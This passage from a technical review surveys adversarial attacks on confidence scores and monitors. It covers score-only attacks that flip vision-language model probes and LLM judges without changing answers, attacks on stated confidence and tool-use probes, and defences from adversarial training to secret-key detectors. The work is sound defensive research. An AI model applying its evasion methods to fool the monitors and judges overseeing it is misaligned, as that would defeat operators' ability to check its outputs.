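The guarantee is weak in practice. For a learner with a 1% error rate, the defence ensures either that fewer than 25% of its answers to attacks are wrong or that the two flag rates differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. An operator could learn almost nothing about a particular input from a difference that small.

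Two examples show how much the outcome depends on the task. In the first, each input contains a public encryption key, an unencrypted bit and an encrypted copy of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so on normal inputs a classifier can read the label from the unencrypted one. An attacker sends inputs in which the two bits are independent. Without the secret key, no efficient classifier can do better than guessing the label, and no efficient monitor can distinguish these inputs from normal ones.

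The second example is a task where whole numbers at or above an unknown threshold are labeled 1 and smaller ones are labeled 0. If the training data include 40 labeled 0 and 43 labeled 1, the defender knows the label of every number except 41 and 42. A monitor that flags only those two makes a joint attack impossible, however much computing power the attacker has.

### Tasks with many correct answers

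Flagging disagreements doesn't work for generative tasks, where two different answers can both be correct. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task on which mitigation succeeds but every fixed defence fails. The task uses digital signatures, which nobody can produce without a secret key. Each training example reveals one new signature, and the only way to collect more is to see more examples.

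An input at level ℓ proves that someone knows ℓ different signatures without revealing them. A correct answer must prove knowledge of at least ℓ + √ℓ signatures, so it is also an input at a higher level. Half of the inputs are encrypted in a way that hides their level but still lets a program compute an encrypted answer.

An attacker defeats a fixed model by feeding its answers back as new inputs. The input level rises each time, until the model needs more signatures than it saw in training and gives a wrong answer. The attacker then sends an encrypted input at that level half the time and an ordinary unencrypted one otherwise. The model gets at least about a quarter of these inputs wrong. Because encryption hides the level, no efficient flagging rule can tell the attacker's inputs from ordinary ones.

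Mitigation works because the defender can collect a few more signatures after the input arrives. Suppose training uses a million examples, and the defender keeps 250,000 signatures from them. An attacker limited to 250,000 examples can't create an input above level 250,000. A correct answer at that level requires 250,000 + √250,000 = 250,500 signatures. The defender therefore needs only 500 more, which it gets by drawing 4,000 fresh examples. This defence never flags anything, so all its protection comes from the new answer.

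The task is artificial, and the proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools are secure. Evidence from practical systems is mixed. Gluch and Goldwasser cite tests by Croce and colleagues (2022) of defences that spend extra computation on each input before answering. Under adaptive attacks, none improved on fixed defences, though all increased the computation needed to answer. They also cite Zaremba and colleagues (2025), who found that language models trained to reason resisted many kinds of attack better when they had more time to reason, with exceptions that included cases where the attacker could cut the reasoning short or divert it.

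## Confidence scores of language and vision-language models

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a softmax over its whole vocabulary at each position, rather than choosing from a short list of labels. A vision-language model works the same way but also takes an image as input. Neither gives a single probability for the whole answer, so the operator has to choose how to compute a confidence score.

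### Four ways to read confidence

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, sorted 19 methods into four families:

- Token probabilities. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Long answers get a low product even when every token is likely, so many methods average the logarithms instead, which here gives a typical probability of 0.71 per token.
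- Internal state. A common example is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right.
- Agreement. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the score measures how similar the answers are. If three of four answers match, the score might be 0.75.
- Self-checking. The operator asks the model for a percentage, or asks whether its answer is true.

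Token probabilities share the most computation with the answer, because both come from the same logits. A probe uses the same activations as the output layer but can weight them differently. Measuring agreement between sampled answers, or asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage, requires further output from the same network. Of these methods, only using a separate model to judge the answer adds a second network.

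However, a score-only attack can change the confidence score without changing the answer, even when both come from the same network. If the model always writes the most likely token, it writes the same text whether that token has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

### Moving the confidence while the answer stays identical

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, measured how far an attack can change a model's confidence. They attacked four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions about images (GQA, VQAv2 and the yes-or-no set POPE). For each model and question set, they used 1,000 questions, half of which the model answered correctly. Like ACE, their attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones.

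The attacker had the model's weights and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The attack ran PGD for 15 steps and kept only images for which the logit of every token in the original answer stayed at least 1 above that of any other token. Khanmohammadi and colleagues then saved each image with pixel values rounded to integers, ran the model again and excluded the 41 of 12,000 images for which the text was not exactly the same.

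They attacked seven scores:

- the probability of the answer's tokens;
- P(IK), a probe that reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything;
- SAPLMA, a probe that reads them at the last token of the answer;
- CCPS, which measures stability when the internal activations change slightly, and a variant of it with usable gradients;
- FULL, which combines the individual scores;
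- COUPLED, a probe limited to eight directions in the activations that determine how far the answer's tokens lead their competitors.

The table shows the median AUROC on GQA. In the last column, the attacker does not know which answers are right, and the median covers only P(IK) and SAPLMA.

| Model | No attack | Attacker knows the right answers | Attacker does not know them |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.797 | 0.016 | 0.291 |
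| Molmo2-4B | 0.780 | 0.009 | 0.353 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.828 | 0.007 | 0.327 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.745 | 0.060 | 0.432 |

When the attacker knew the right answers, the attack almost completely reversed the ranking. Across all models and question sets, 83 of the 84 results fell below chance. The damage might have been greater, but images kept their original scores when the attack found no harmful change.

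In the last column, the attacker uses the model's original confidence instead of the true labels that ACE needs, lowering high scores and raising low ones. This works because the original ranking is informative. For InternVL on GQA, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.814, so completely reversing its ranking would give 0.186. The attack lowered it to 0.293.

### What holding the answer fixed leaves free

Keeping the text identical fixes only the most likely token at each position, so the attack could be changing the other probabilities a great deal. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and attacked token distributions to 0.2 at every position. SAPLMA still fell below chance in all twelve combinations, and the attack did on average 62% of the damage it had done without the limit. With a limit of 0.05, SAPLMA fell below chance in only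 four combinations.

The Gemma results are the clearest evidence that an attack can change the score without a matching change in the model's answers. Under the looser limit, Gemma's sampled answers under attack differed from the original ones no more than two sets of original samples differed from each other. SAPLMA's AUROC on POPE still fell from 0.748 to 0.061, and without the limit it fell to 0.009.

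To describe how the ranking fails, they split the pairs of right and wrong answers into those with the same text and those with different text:

AUROC = w · A(same) + (1 − w) · A(different),

where w is the share of pairs with the same text, and each A is the AUROC within one group. For two answers of "yes", the text cannot show which is right, so the score has to come from something else. The attack can make the ranges of scores that the two images can reach overlap, after which no threshold separates them. For answers with different text, it moves each score on its own.

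COUPLED on Molmo and POPE gave the only result above chance. About half the pairs had the same text, and the attack could not make the ranges overlap for 64% of them. The formula gives 0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 = 0.520, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The split holds for any set of scores, so it shows where the failure occurs but not why some scores move less than others.

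COUPLED also resisted the attack better than the other scores on Gemma and on Molmo's other question sets, though it still fell below chance. This is probably because it is computed from the directions that determine the answer, and the attacker had to limit movement along these to preserve the text. Using the same computation as the answer can therefore make a score harder to attack alone, whereas it makes a joint attack on softmax confidence easier. But COUPLED was also weaker than the other scores before the attack, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.74, and it gave no useful protection on InternVL or LLaVA.

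Long answers made the attack harder. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues prompted the models to reason, typical answers had 77 to 97 tokens, and only about 3% of the attack's steps preserved the text. Token probability still fell below chance on all four models. P(IK) and SAPLMA fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 on Gemma and Molmo, but stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA. No property they examined, including model size, predicted this difference. Because so few steps were usable, a better search might also defeat P(IK) and SAPLMA on InternVL and LLaVA.

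### When the monitor does more harm than good

Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured the practical damage by using FULL as a monitor, with a threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on unattacked images. They kept that threshold during the attack and adjusted the results to each model's usual error rate. The table shows the accuracy of accepted answers on GQA.

| Model | Accept everything | Monitor, no attack | Monitor, attack on token probability | Monitor, attack on FULL |
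|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 79.8% | 95.6% | 78.6% | 61.7% |
| Molmo2-4B | 83.2% | 96.4% | 81.6% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 85.9% | 97.3% | 82.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.2% | 93.8% | 90.1% | 56.5% |

In all twelve combinations, using the monitor was less accurate than accepting every answer when the attack targeted FULL directly. Attacking token probability had the same result in eight of them. In the worst of these cases, InternVL on POPE, the attack changed 84.8% of the wrong answers from rejected to accepted.

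The attacker needs a lot of access to do this. Images built to attack one model reduced the AUROC of another model's token probability by at most 0.051, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 on the model they were built for. A single change applied to every image had little more effect than random noise. ACE transferred much better between image classifiers, but it used a larger budget.

An attacker who can modify the model can also make probes and other scores less reliable on the same answer text, as Min, Pham and colleagues (2026) did in *CORVUS* by fine-tuning small add-on modules.

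### Trained probes and a second model as judge

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also trained probes to resist the attack. On Gemma and POPE, a probe trained with little weight on robustness had an AUROC of 0.865 without an attack and 0.061 under attack. More weight on robustness raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered the AUROC without an attack to 0.629. The best result was on LLaVA and POPE, where the AUROC was 0.755 without an attack and 0.536 under attack.

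No probe exceeded 0.55 under attack, the cutoff for robustness set in advance. That cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but 0.536 is close to guessing. The tests involved training only the small probe and left the model's activations unchanged, so they do not rule out a robust score from a model that is itself trained for robustness.

Averaging SAPLMA's score over noisy copies of the image did not protect it against an attack designed with the noise included. With LLaVA on GQA, the AUROC was 0.200 under that attack, compared with 0.784 under an attack designed without the noise.

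Using a separate model to check the first is the closest test of the idea that two targets are harder to attack than one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had a second vision-language model judge whether the first one's answer was right, in twelve pairings. The table shows the judge's mean AUROC as the attacker gains access to the judge. The last column excludes three pairings in which the gradients used in the attack did not match the judge exactly.

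| Attacker's access to the judge | All 12 pairings | 9 pairings with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Sees accept or reject | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Sees the score | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Has the weights | 0.287 | 0.223 |

The second and third rows are too close to rank. An attacker with both models' weights could reverse the judge's ranking without changing the first model's answer, so the second network did not prevent the attack. The attack was much weaker without access to the judge, but the judge was not very good to begin with, and its lead over guessing still fell by more than half, from 0.155 to 0.071. Part of that drop occurred because the test used the true labels to choose the worst image for each question.

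When Molmo judged Gemma's answers, the attack with full access lowered the AUROC only from 0.754 to 0.744. The attack used an inexact copy of Molmo's image preprocessing, so this is another example of how a faulty gradient can look like robustness.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues summarize these results in terms of reachability, meaning how far an attacker can move a score without changing the answer. For the model's own scores, they measured reachability with the same attack that caused the damage, so it cannot predict which scores will fail. Reachability is more useful for the judge, where attackers with only query access failed mainly on the answers the judge had been most certain about before the attack.

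### Agreement between repeated answers

None of the seven scores measures agreement between repeated answers. In principle, an attack on agreement resembles Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout, because it has to influence many random outputs at once. In the Gemma test, the probe failed under the limit of 0.2, but sampled answers hardly changed, so an agreement score should have stayed about the same. However, an attacker who wanted to change agreement would not keep to that limit.

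Two other studies included agreement scores, but neither optimized an attack against them. Bakman and colleagues added a prompt telling Llama-3-8B to answer confidently and avoid hesitation, and used an automated search to find a similar prompt for GPT-4o-mini. These prompts made many scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but agreement scores degraded less than the others. Typing errors and earlier chat messages had little effect on most scores.

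*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) studied language models that use software tools. The attacks were designed to change the model's actions, not its confidence scores. The table gives the AUROC of four scores for detecting wrong tool calls by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Score | No attack | Prompt injection | System override | Tool poisoning |
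|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.431 | 0.731 |
| Token entropy | 0.736 | 0.763 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| Token log-probability | 0.729 | 0.759 | 0.744 | 0.756 |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.677 | 0.718 | 0.730 | 0.673 |

The probe was trained only on ordinary tasks, and on one model it did worse than chance under one kind of attack that did not target it. This did not happen on the two other models tested. The other scores were stable here, but the attack did not target them either, so this is a weak test of their robustness.

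### Attacks on stated confidence

An attacker can change an image's pixels by a small amount, such as 8/255 of their range, but can change text only in discrete steps. As with links in a graph, even a single edit may change the answer. The attacker may also see only the model's replies. If those replies state a confidence percentage, the attacker can use it to check after each query whether an edit has worked.

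Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, used the percentage this way. Their main tests covered Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and smaller tests covered Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier. The questions came from general, medical and multi-step reasoning sets. The models gave a percentage directly, after reasoning, or for each reasoning step, or their percentages were averaged over several replies.

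Two of the attacks delete each word in turn to see which words affect the stated confidence most, then edit those first. One replaces them with synonyms, and the other uses both synonyms and misspellings. Of two simpler attacks, one makes random typing errors and the other makes random substitutions, swaps and deletions. All were meant to lower confidence while preserving the meaning of the text.

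Confidence fell on under 5% to 85% of questions, depending on the test, and the average drop on those questions was about 20 percentage points. Results were similar for the larger models. On GPT-4o, the attack with misspellings lowered confidence on 46.7% of questions, by an average of 11.9 points, and changed 25% of the answers that had been right. These attacks therefore change answers as well as confidence, unlike the score-only attacks that Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran.

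Obadinma and Zhu also searched for a string of words that, when added to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), lowers confidence on many questions. One version combined words related to uncertainty, and another produced more natural text. The table compares both with random words about confidence.

| Added text | Llama-3-8B: mean drop | Llama-3-8B: right answers changed | GPT-3.5: mean drop | GPT-3.5: right answers changed |
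|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 points | 45.2% | 0.8 points | 5.9% |
| Optimized words | 10.3 points | 55.9% | 1.6 points | 6.9% |
| Optimized natural text | 3.4 points | 7.2% | 6.7 points | 6.5% |

The search helped lower confidence, by as much as 29.5 points in one test. It did much less to change the model's answers, since random words changed nearly as many answers on Llama-3-8B.

For a monitor, the small drops in confidence may be more worrying than the large ones. Obadinma and Zhu found that existing attacks on a sentiment test reduced accuracy but lowered stated confidence by at most 5%. As they removed words from a question in order of importance, the answers changed more often, but average confidence moved by less than 15% even with most of the question gone. A score that stays high whatever the input is hard to push down, but a monitor that relies on it will also miss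 ordinary label attacks. They did not test attacks that raise confidence, but expected little room for an increase because the models rarely gave low percentages.

None of the defences tested worked well. Neither paraphrasing the prompt nor SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the prompt, reliably undid the attack, and both often changed the stated confidence on harmless prompts. Paraphrasing did so on 34% to 92% of them for Llama-3-8B, and SmoothLLM on at least 71.5%. A filter for unusual text and a commercial-style screening tool, LLM-Guard, missed most of the attacks that had lowered confidence.

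## Ways to make a confidence score harder to attack

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried to harden a confidence score by training small probes without changing the network beneath them, but a defender who controls the network's training can change the network too.

### Adversarial training of the classifier

In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD looks for a small change to each training image that raises the loss. The network then learns to give the changed images their correct labels. The aim is for the predicted label to stay the same under any change within the attack's budget.

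Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that this protects uncertainty estimates too. Their theory covers two classes, A and B. Suppose that a share z of the images with a certain appearance belong to A. Ordinary training does best by giving A the probability z. Now suppose an attacker can always shift the probability of the correct class down by β. If the network gives A the probability α on the clean image, the average loss is

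−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β).

The training loss is smallest when the network's confidence is α = z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, α is 0.74, so adversarial training makes the network less confident than it should be on clean images. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes overconfidence attacks harder, because the entropy starts higher and has further to fall. But they don't account for how operators set thresholds. If training lowers the confidence of every answer, the operator has to lower the confidence threshold to keep accepting the same share of answers, and the attacks may be no harder than before. A smaller β would help the defender, but the theory takes β as given. Their argument about underconfidence attacks is stronger, because with two classes, entropy peaks at the class boundary, and adversarial training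 makes that boundary harder to reach.

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. For each image, they ran PGD for 150 steps to raise the entropy and again to lower it. The difference between the two results is the uncertainty span. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a possible 2.30. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91. The CIFAR-10 range excludes one network with a span of 0.15, because networks of its type are known to mask their gradients.

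This comparison ranks only robust classifiers, so it can't show how much adversarial training helped. In a test on networks that label every pixel, Ledda and colleagues measured an average span of 2.64 for an ordinary network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one, out of a possible 3.04. The two networks also had different designs, which may explain part of the gap.

A narrow span doesn't guarantee a robust monitor. With two classes, dividing all the logits by 100 would shrink the span to almost nothing, yet an attacker could reverse the order of the answers as easily as before. Such compression may partly explain the good result of the CIFAR-10 network with the span of 0.34. Its accuracy under label attacks is 52%, among the lowest in the group, and on clean images its average confidence is about 39 points below its accuracy.

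Tests of whether the score still ranks unfamiliar images as more uncertain than familiar ones are more informative. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes, and attacked the unfamiliar ones to lower their entropy. With perturbations of 8/255, the AUROC of five robust networks fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68, and that of a sixth fell from 0.84 to 0.35. Five of the six still did better than the dropout networks and ensembles in the group's 2023 tests, which had no adversarial training and ended up rejecting familiar images first. An attacker who also raised the entropy of familiar images could lower the AUROC further.

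#### Why ACE seemed to show the opposite

Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection against ACE, their score-only attack. They compared an ordinary EfficientNetB0 with one trained using AdvProp. The table gives AURC × 1,000, where lower is better.

| Attack | Ordinary network | AdvProp network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| White-box, ε = 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
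| White-box, ε = 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |

The AdvProp network was much more resistant at the smaller budget in each setting. At ε = 0.0005, its ranking was better than a random order, which would score about 234, while the ordinary network's was worse. At ε = 0.005, the AdvProp network came within 1% of its worst possible score of 574. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that adversarial training fails because it uses changes much larger than ACE needs. That explanation fits poorly with a network that resisted small changes and failed against larger ones.

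The choice of network probably accounts for part of the disagreement with Ledda and colleagues. AdvProp trains on attacked images mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary ones, and normalizes the two kinds separately as it does so. The RobustBench networks were trained to withstand attacks.

The two studies also gave the attacker different goals. Suppose a correct answer has an entropy of 1.0, a wrong answer has 1.2, and an attack can raise or lower either by 0.15. The span is then 0.30, narrower than that of any RobustBench network with a reliable result. An attacker without the true labels might lower both values, to 0.85 and 1.05, which keeps them in the same order. ACE uses the true labels, so it can reverse the order by raising the correct answer's entropy to 1.15 and lowering the wrong answer's to 1.05. An attack can therefore ruin the AURC even when the span is small.

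Emde and colleagues used a third measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), with attacks that preserve the label. The table shows the ECE before an attack and after the most harmful of four attacks, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 18.8% | 3.7% | 47.2% |
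| Adversarial | 20.7% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 13.5% |

Adversarial training made calibration error less sensitive to attack on both datasets. This was a clear gain on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated before any attack than the ordinary network was after one. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network's error probably came from underconfidence, because an attack that raised its confidence reduced the error from 9.0% to 0.9%. An operator could correct underconfidence by rescaling the scores, but this would also magnify the effect of an attack.

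Adversarial training also lowers accuracy. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Ledda and colleagues' list classifies 64% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50 that Galil and El-Yaniv attacked. But adversarial training protects against label attacks, and this protection also strengthens systems that include a detector, as in Yun and colleagues' tests.

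### Training the score or the detector

Ordinary adversarial training demands the right label under attack. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, settle for an unsure network, because a monitor can reject unsure answers. During training, an attack looks for the change δ that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. The network then learns to output a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ. The weight shrinks as the change grows:

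λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.

With ten classes and ρ = 10, a change that uses a tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35 and a target probability of 0.41 for the correct class. At half the budget, the target is 0.10, the same as for every other class. The hope is that the network's confidence stays low for larger changes in the same direction, so that they fail too.

This training makes joint attacks harder but underconfidence attacks easier. The network is trained to lose confidence after a small change in a harmful direction, so an attacker who wants correct answers rejected can use those changes. The method is also harder to test, because the gradient is little help in finding an attack wherever the output is nearly uniform.

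Obadinma and colleagues proposed training on attacks that maximize miscalibration, along with a correction that moves low scores into a higher range. Such a correction can restore the general level of confidence, but if it preserves the order of the scores, it can't repair a ranking that an attack has reversed.

#### Detectors trained on joint attacks

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) trains only the detector, a separate image network, and leaves the classifier unchanged. The detector first learns to recognize ordinary PGD attacks, then trains for 20 more passes through the data on attacks that target both the classifier and the detector, made with orthogonal gradient descent.

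The tests covered six detector designs on CIFAR-10, house numbers and 50 ImageNet classes, with an attack budget of 16/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. The extra training reduced the success rate of joint attacks from between 37% and 100% of images to between 0% and 6%. The detectors also detected most attacks built against classifiers they had not trained with.

Tramèr's theorem gives a reason to doubt these results. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the study classified 94% of clean images correctly. If its detector wrongly rejected 5% of images and let almost no attacks through, the robust accuracy with detection would be about 89% at 16/255. By the theorem, someone with unlimited computation could then build a plain classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255, but the best CIFAR-10 classifier in Ledda and colleagues' list reaches 71%.

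The attacks also tended to succeed less often as the budget grew, with success rates of up to 17% at smaller budgets. A good attack can't become weaker with a larger budget, because every smaller change is still allowed. One possible cause is the step size of 0.03, nearly half the full budget, which could make the search overshoot. The attack's loss also levelled off early, at a high value. Lapid and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness, but useless gradients would produce the same curve.

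Lapid and colleagues tested only with PGD and the two descent methods of Bryniarski and colleagues. A stronger test would use smaller steps, many restarts and attacks unlike the one used in training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, which was also trained on joint attacks, still accepted more than half of the attacks that had fooled its classifier.

Lapid and colleagues say their method has no trade-off with clean accuracy because it doesn't change the classifier. But the detector rejects 5% of ordinary inputs, so users lose those. The training also takes considerably more computation than ordinary adversarial training, so the study used only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

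### Guarantees from added noise

Randomized smoothing is the most common way to certify a large network, which means proving a limit on how much any allowed change to the input can affect the output. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and averages the results. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the average can't change abruptly.

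This limits how far an attacker can move a confidence score. If the averaged probability of a class is p, then after any change with an L2 length of at most R, it lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With p = 0.9 and σ = R = 0.25, the confidence stays between 0.61 and 0.99.

The same formula gives the smallest change each type of attack could need. Suppose the correct class has an averaged probability of 0.9, σ is 0.25 and the monitor's threshold is 0.8.

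| Attack | What has to happen | Guaranteed minimum change |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Label | Correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Joint | A wrong class rises from at most 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.53 |

In this example, the guarantee against a joint attack extends 66% further than the one against a label attack. But an attacker may need only a third as much change to get the correct answer rejected as to alter the label. All three distances are small. A change of 0.32 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each pixel value by about one and a half brightness levels.

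Smoothing is also slow. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image. The average over these copies is an estimate, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which they set at 0.1%.

#### Certified calibration

Bounding each confidence score doesn't directly bound calibration, which depends on many predictions together. Emde and colleagues first solved this for the Brier score, the average squared difference between each prediction's confidence and its outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the worst case, every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer has its highest. If one right and one wrong answer both have a confidence of 0.9, with the range of 0.61 to 0.99 given above, the Brier score could rise from 0.41 to 0.56.

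The ECE is harder to bound because errors within a bin can cancel out. One right and one wrong answer, both with confidence 0.5, contribute no error if they share a bin. The worst case therefore depends on which answers an attacker can move into which bins. Emde and colleagues search over the confidences and bin assignments together. They call the result an approximate certificate because the search finds a bad combination without proving that it is the worst. The true worst-case ECE could be higher.

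They also fine-tuned networks on attacks that maximize the Brier score or the approximate calibration error. The table shows the lowest errors on CIFAR-10 among networks whose certified accuracy (the share of images provably classified correctly at that budget) is within three points of the best.

| L2 budget | Certified accuracy | Calibration error, adversarial training | Calibration error, after fine-tuning |
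|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The gains are clear only at larger budgets, where the certified error is so high that the confidence score means little. At a budget of 0.5, confidence and accuracy could still differ by an average of 41 points. The bound also covers only predictions with certified labels, which leaves out many images at that budget. The fine-tuning added about 3% to the computing time of the adversarial training it builds on, but made little difference on ImageNet.

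#### Bounds for each bin in medical imaging

*CalCErt* avoids both the noise and the extra training. It bounds the calibration error in each confidence bin of an existing classifier by adding three terms:

- the error measured on clean images;
- an allowance for sampling error, √(log(2/0.05)/(2m)), where m is the number of images in the bin;
- the steepest slope of the confidence score in the bin, multiplied by the budget R.

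For example, suppose a bin has 200 images, a measured error of 0.04 and a steepest slope of 0.5. The sampling allowance is 0.096, and with R = 0.1 the slope term is 0.05, so the bound is about 0.19.

This is weaker than a true certificate, because the slope at the clean image may not be the steepest slope within the budget. At a confidence of 0.999, for instance, the softmax curve is almost flat, but it steepens as the confidence falls. A more basic problem is that the sampling allowance covers only chance differences in accuracy, whereas an attacker who changes labels lowers the accuracy on purpose. If an attack made every answer in a bin wrong while keeping the confidence at 0.9, the error would be 0.9, regardless of the bound. *CalCErt* acknowledges that it doesn't protect accuracy.

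In tests of vision transformers on eight sets of medical images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins. It was typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the measured error, a large gap for a quantity that runs from 0 to 1. On three sets where the test images came from a different distribution, the bound for a convolutional network held in only 23% to 57% of bins.

#### Prediction sets that survive an attack

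Conformal prediction replaces the classifier's single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The defender uses separate labelled images to choose a threshold t, so that the classifier gives the correct class a probability of at least t on about 90% of them. For a new image, the set includes every class whose probability is at least t.

An attacker can remove the correct class from the prediction set by pushing its probability below the threshold t. Gendler and colleagues (2022) combine conformal prediction with smoothing to prevent this. Smoothing limits how far an attack can reduce the probability, so the defender lowers the threshold by that amount in advance. With t = 0.3, σ = 0.25 and an L2 budget of 0.125, the lowered threshold is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.3) − 0.5) = 0.15. If the averaged probabilities are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the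 ordinary set is {cat} and the robust set is {cat, dog}.

The guarantee requires larger sets, even when nobody is attacking. It is also an average over images, so it doesn't promise 90% coverage for any particular image. An attacker can still make the sets larger, which works like an underconfidence attack if the system sends every set with more than one label to a person.

Certified detectors offer another kind of guarantee, but their measured gains have been close to the factor of two in Tramèr's theorem.

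### Keeping the monitor secret

A defender can also try to withhold information the attacker needs. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box tests, in which the attacker used ten ResNet50 networks as a substitute for the target model, show how much the attack's effect depends on knowing the target's design. The table shows how much ACE increased AURC (× 1,000) at ε = 0.005.

| Target | Attacker has the weights | Attacker uses the substitute | Share of the damage |
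|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 485.5 | 367.0 | 76% |
| DenseNet161 | 454.8 | 143.0 | 31% |
| MobileNetV2 | 535.1 | 147.2 | 28% |
| VGG16 | 491.8 | 127.3 | 26% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 484.2 | 116.0 | 24% |

An attacker who guessed the design correctly did about three quarters as much damage as one who had the weights, and an attacker who guessed wrong did about a quarter as much. Hiding the design therefore helps somewhat, but even the weaker attacks more than doubled the AURC of every target. Attacks don't always transfer this well. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' tests, attacks on one vision-language model hardly affected the confidence scores of another.

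Kerckhoffs' principle distinguishes a secret key from a secret method because a defender can replace a leaked key far more easily than a method. But a key helps only if an attack built for one key usually fails against a system with a different key. The parameters of Metzen and colleagues' detector did not meet this condition, because most attacks on one trained copy also fooled another. The honeypot defence's secret signature failed because an attacker could estimate it from the network's behaviour.

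*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built around a key with one secret bit per pixel value.

1. Multiply each pixel value, between 0 and 1, by a power of ten and drop the decimals. With a factor of 100, a value of 0.38 becomes 38.
2. Replace the result with a neighbouring prime number. The secret bit decides whether this is the one below or the one above, here 37 or 41.
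3. Divide by the same power of ten, which gives 0.37 or 0.41.
4. Find which reference images are closest to the rounded image, and which are closest to the original in the network's feature space.
5. Pass six measures of the mismatch between the two neighbourhoods to a small classifier, which accepts or rejects the image.

The idea is that an attack moves the image far in the feature space but only slightly in the rounded space. Kaul and colleagues report that the method detects many kinds of attack well, including adaptive ones.

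They also state a guarantee that small enough changes to a pixel leave its rounded value unchanged, but as stated it fails for some values because it ignores the decimals dropped in the first step. For 0.38, the stated safe distance is 0.01. However, lowering the pixel by only 0.001, to 0.379, turns the 38 into 37, which is already prime. If the secret bit selects the upper neighbour, the rounded value drops from 0.41 to 0.37.

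The key may also hide little. With a factor of 10,000, which Kaul and colleagues use in their examples, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so changing a secret bit moves a pixel value by no more than 0.0036, which is less than one brightness level. Detectors with different keys therefore receive almost the same image, and an attack built with guessed bits has a good chance of working against the real ones. An attacker could also optimize against many random keys at once, as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout. Building attacks for one set of bits and counting how many get past a detector that uses another would directly measure how much protection the key adds.
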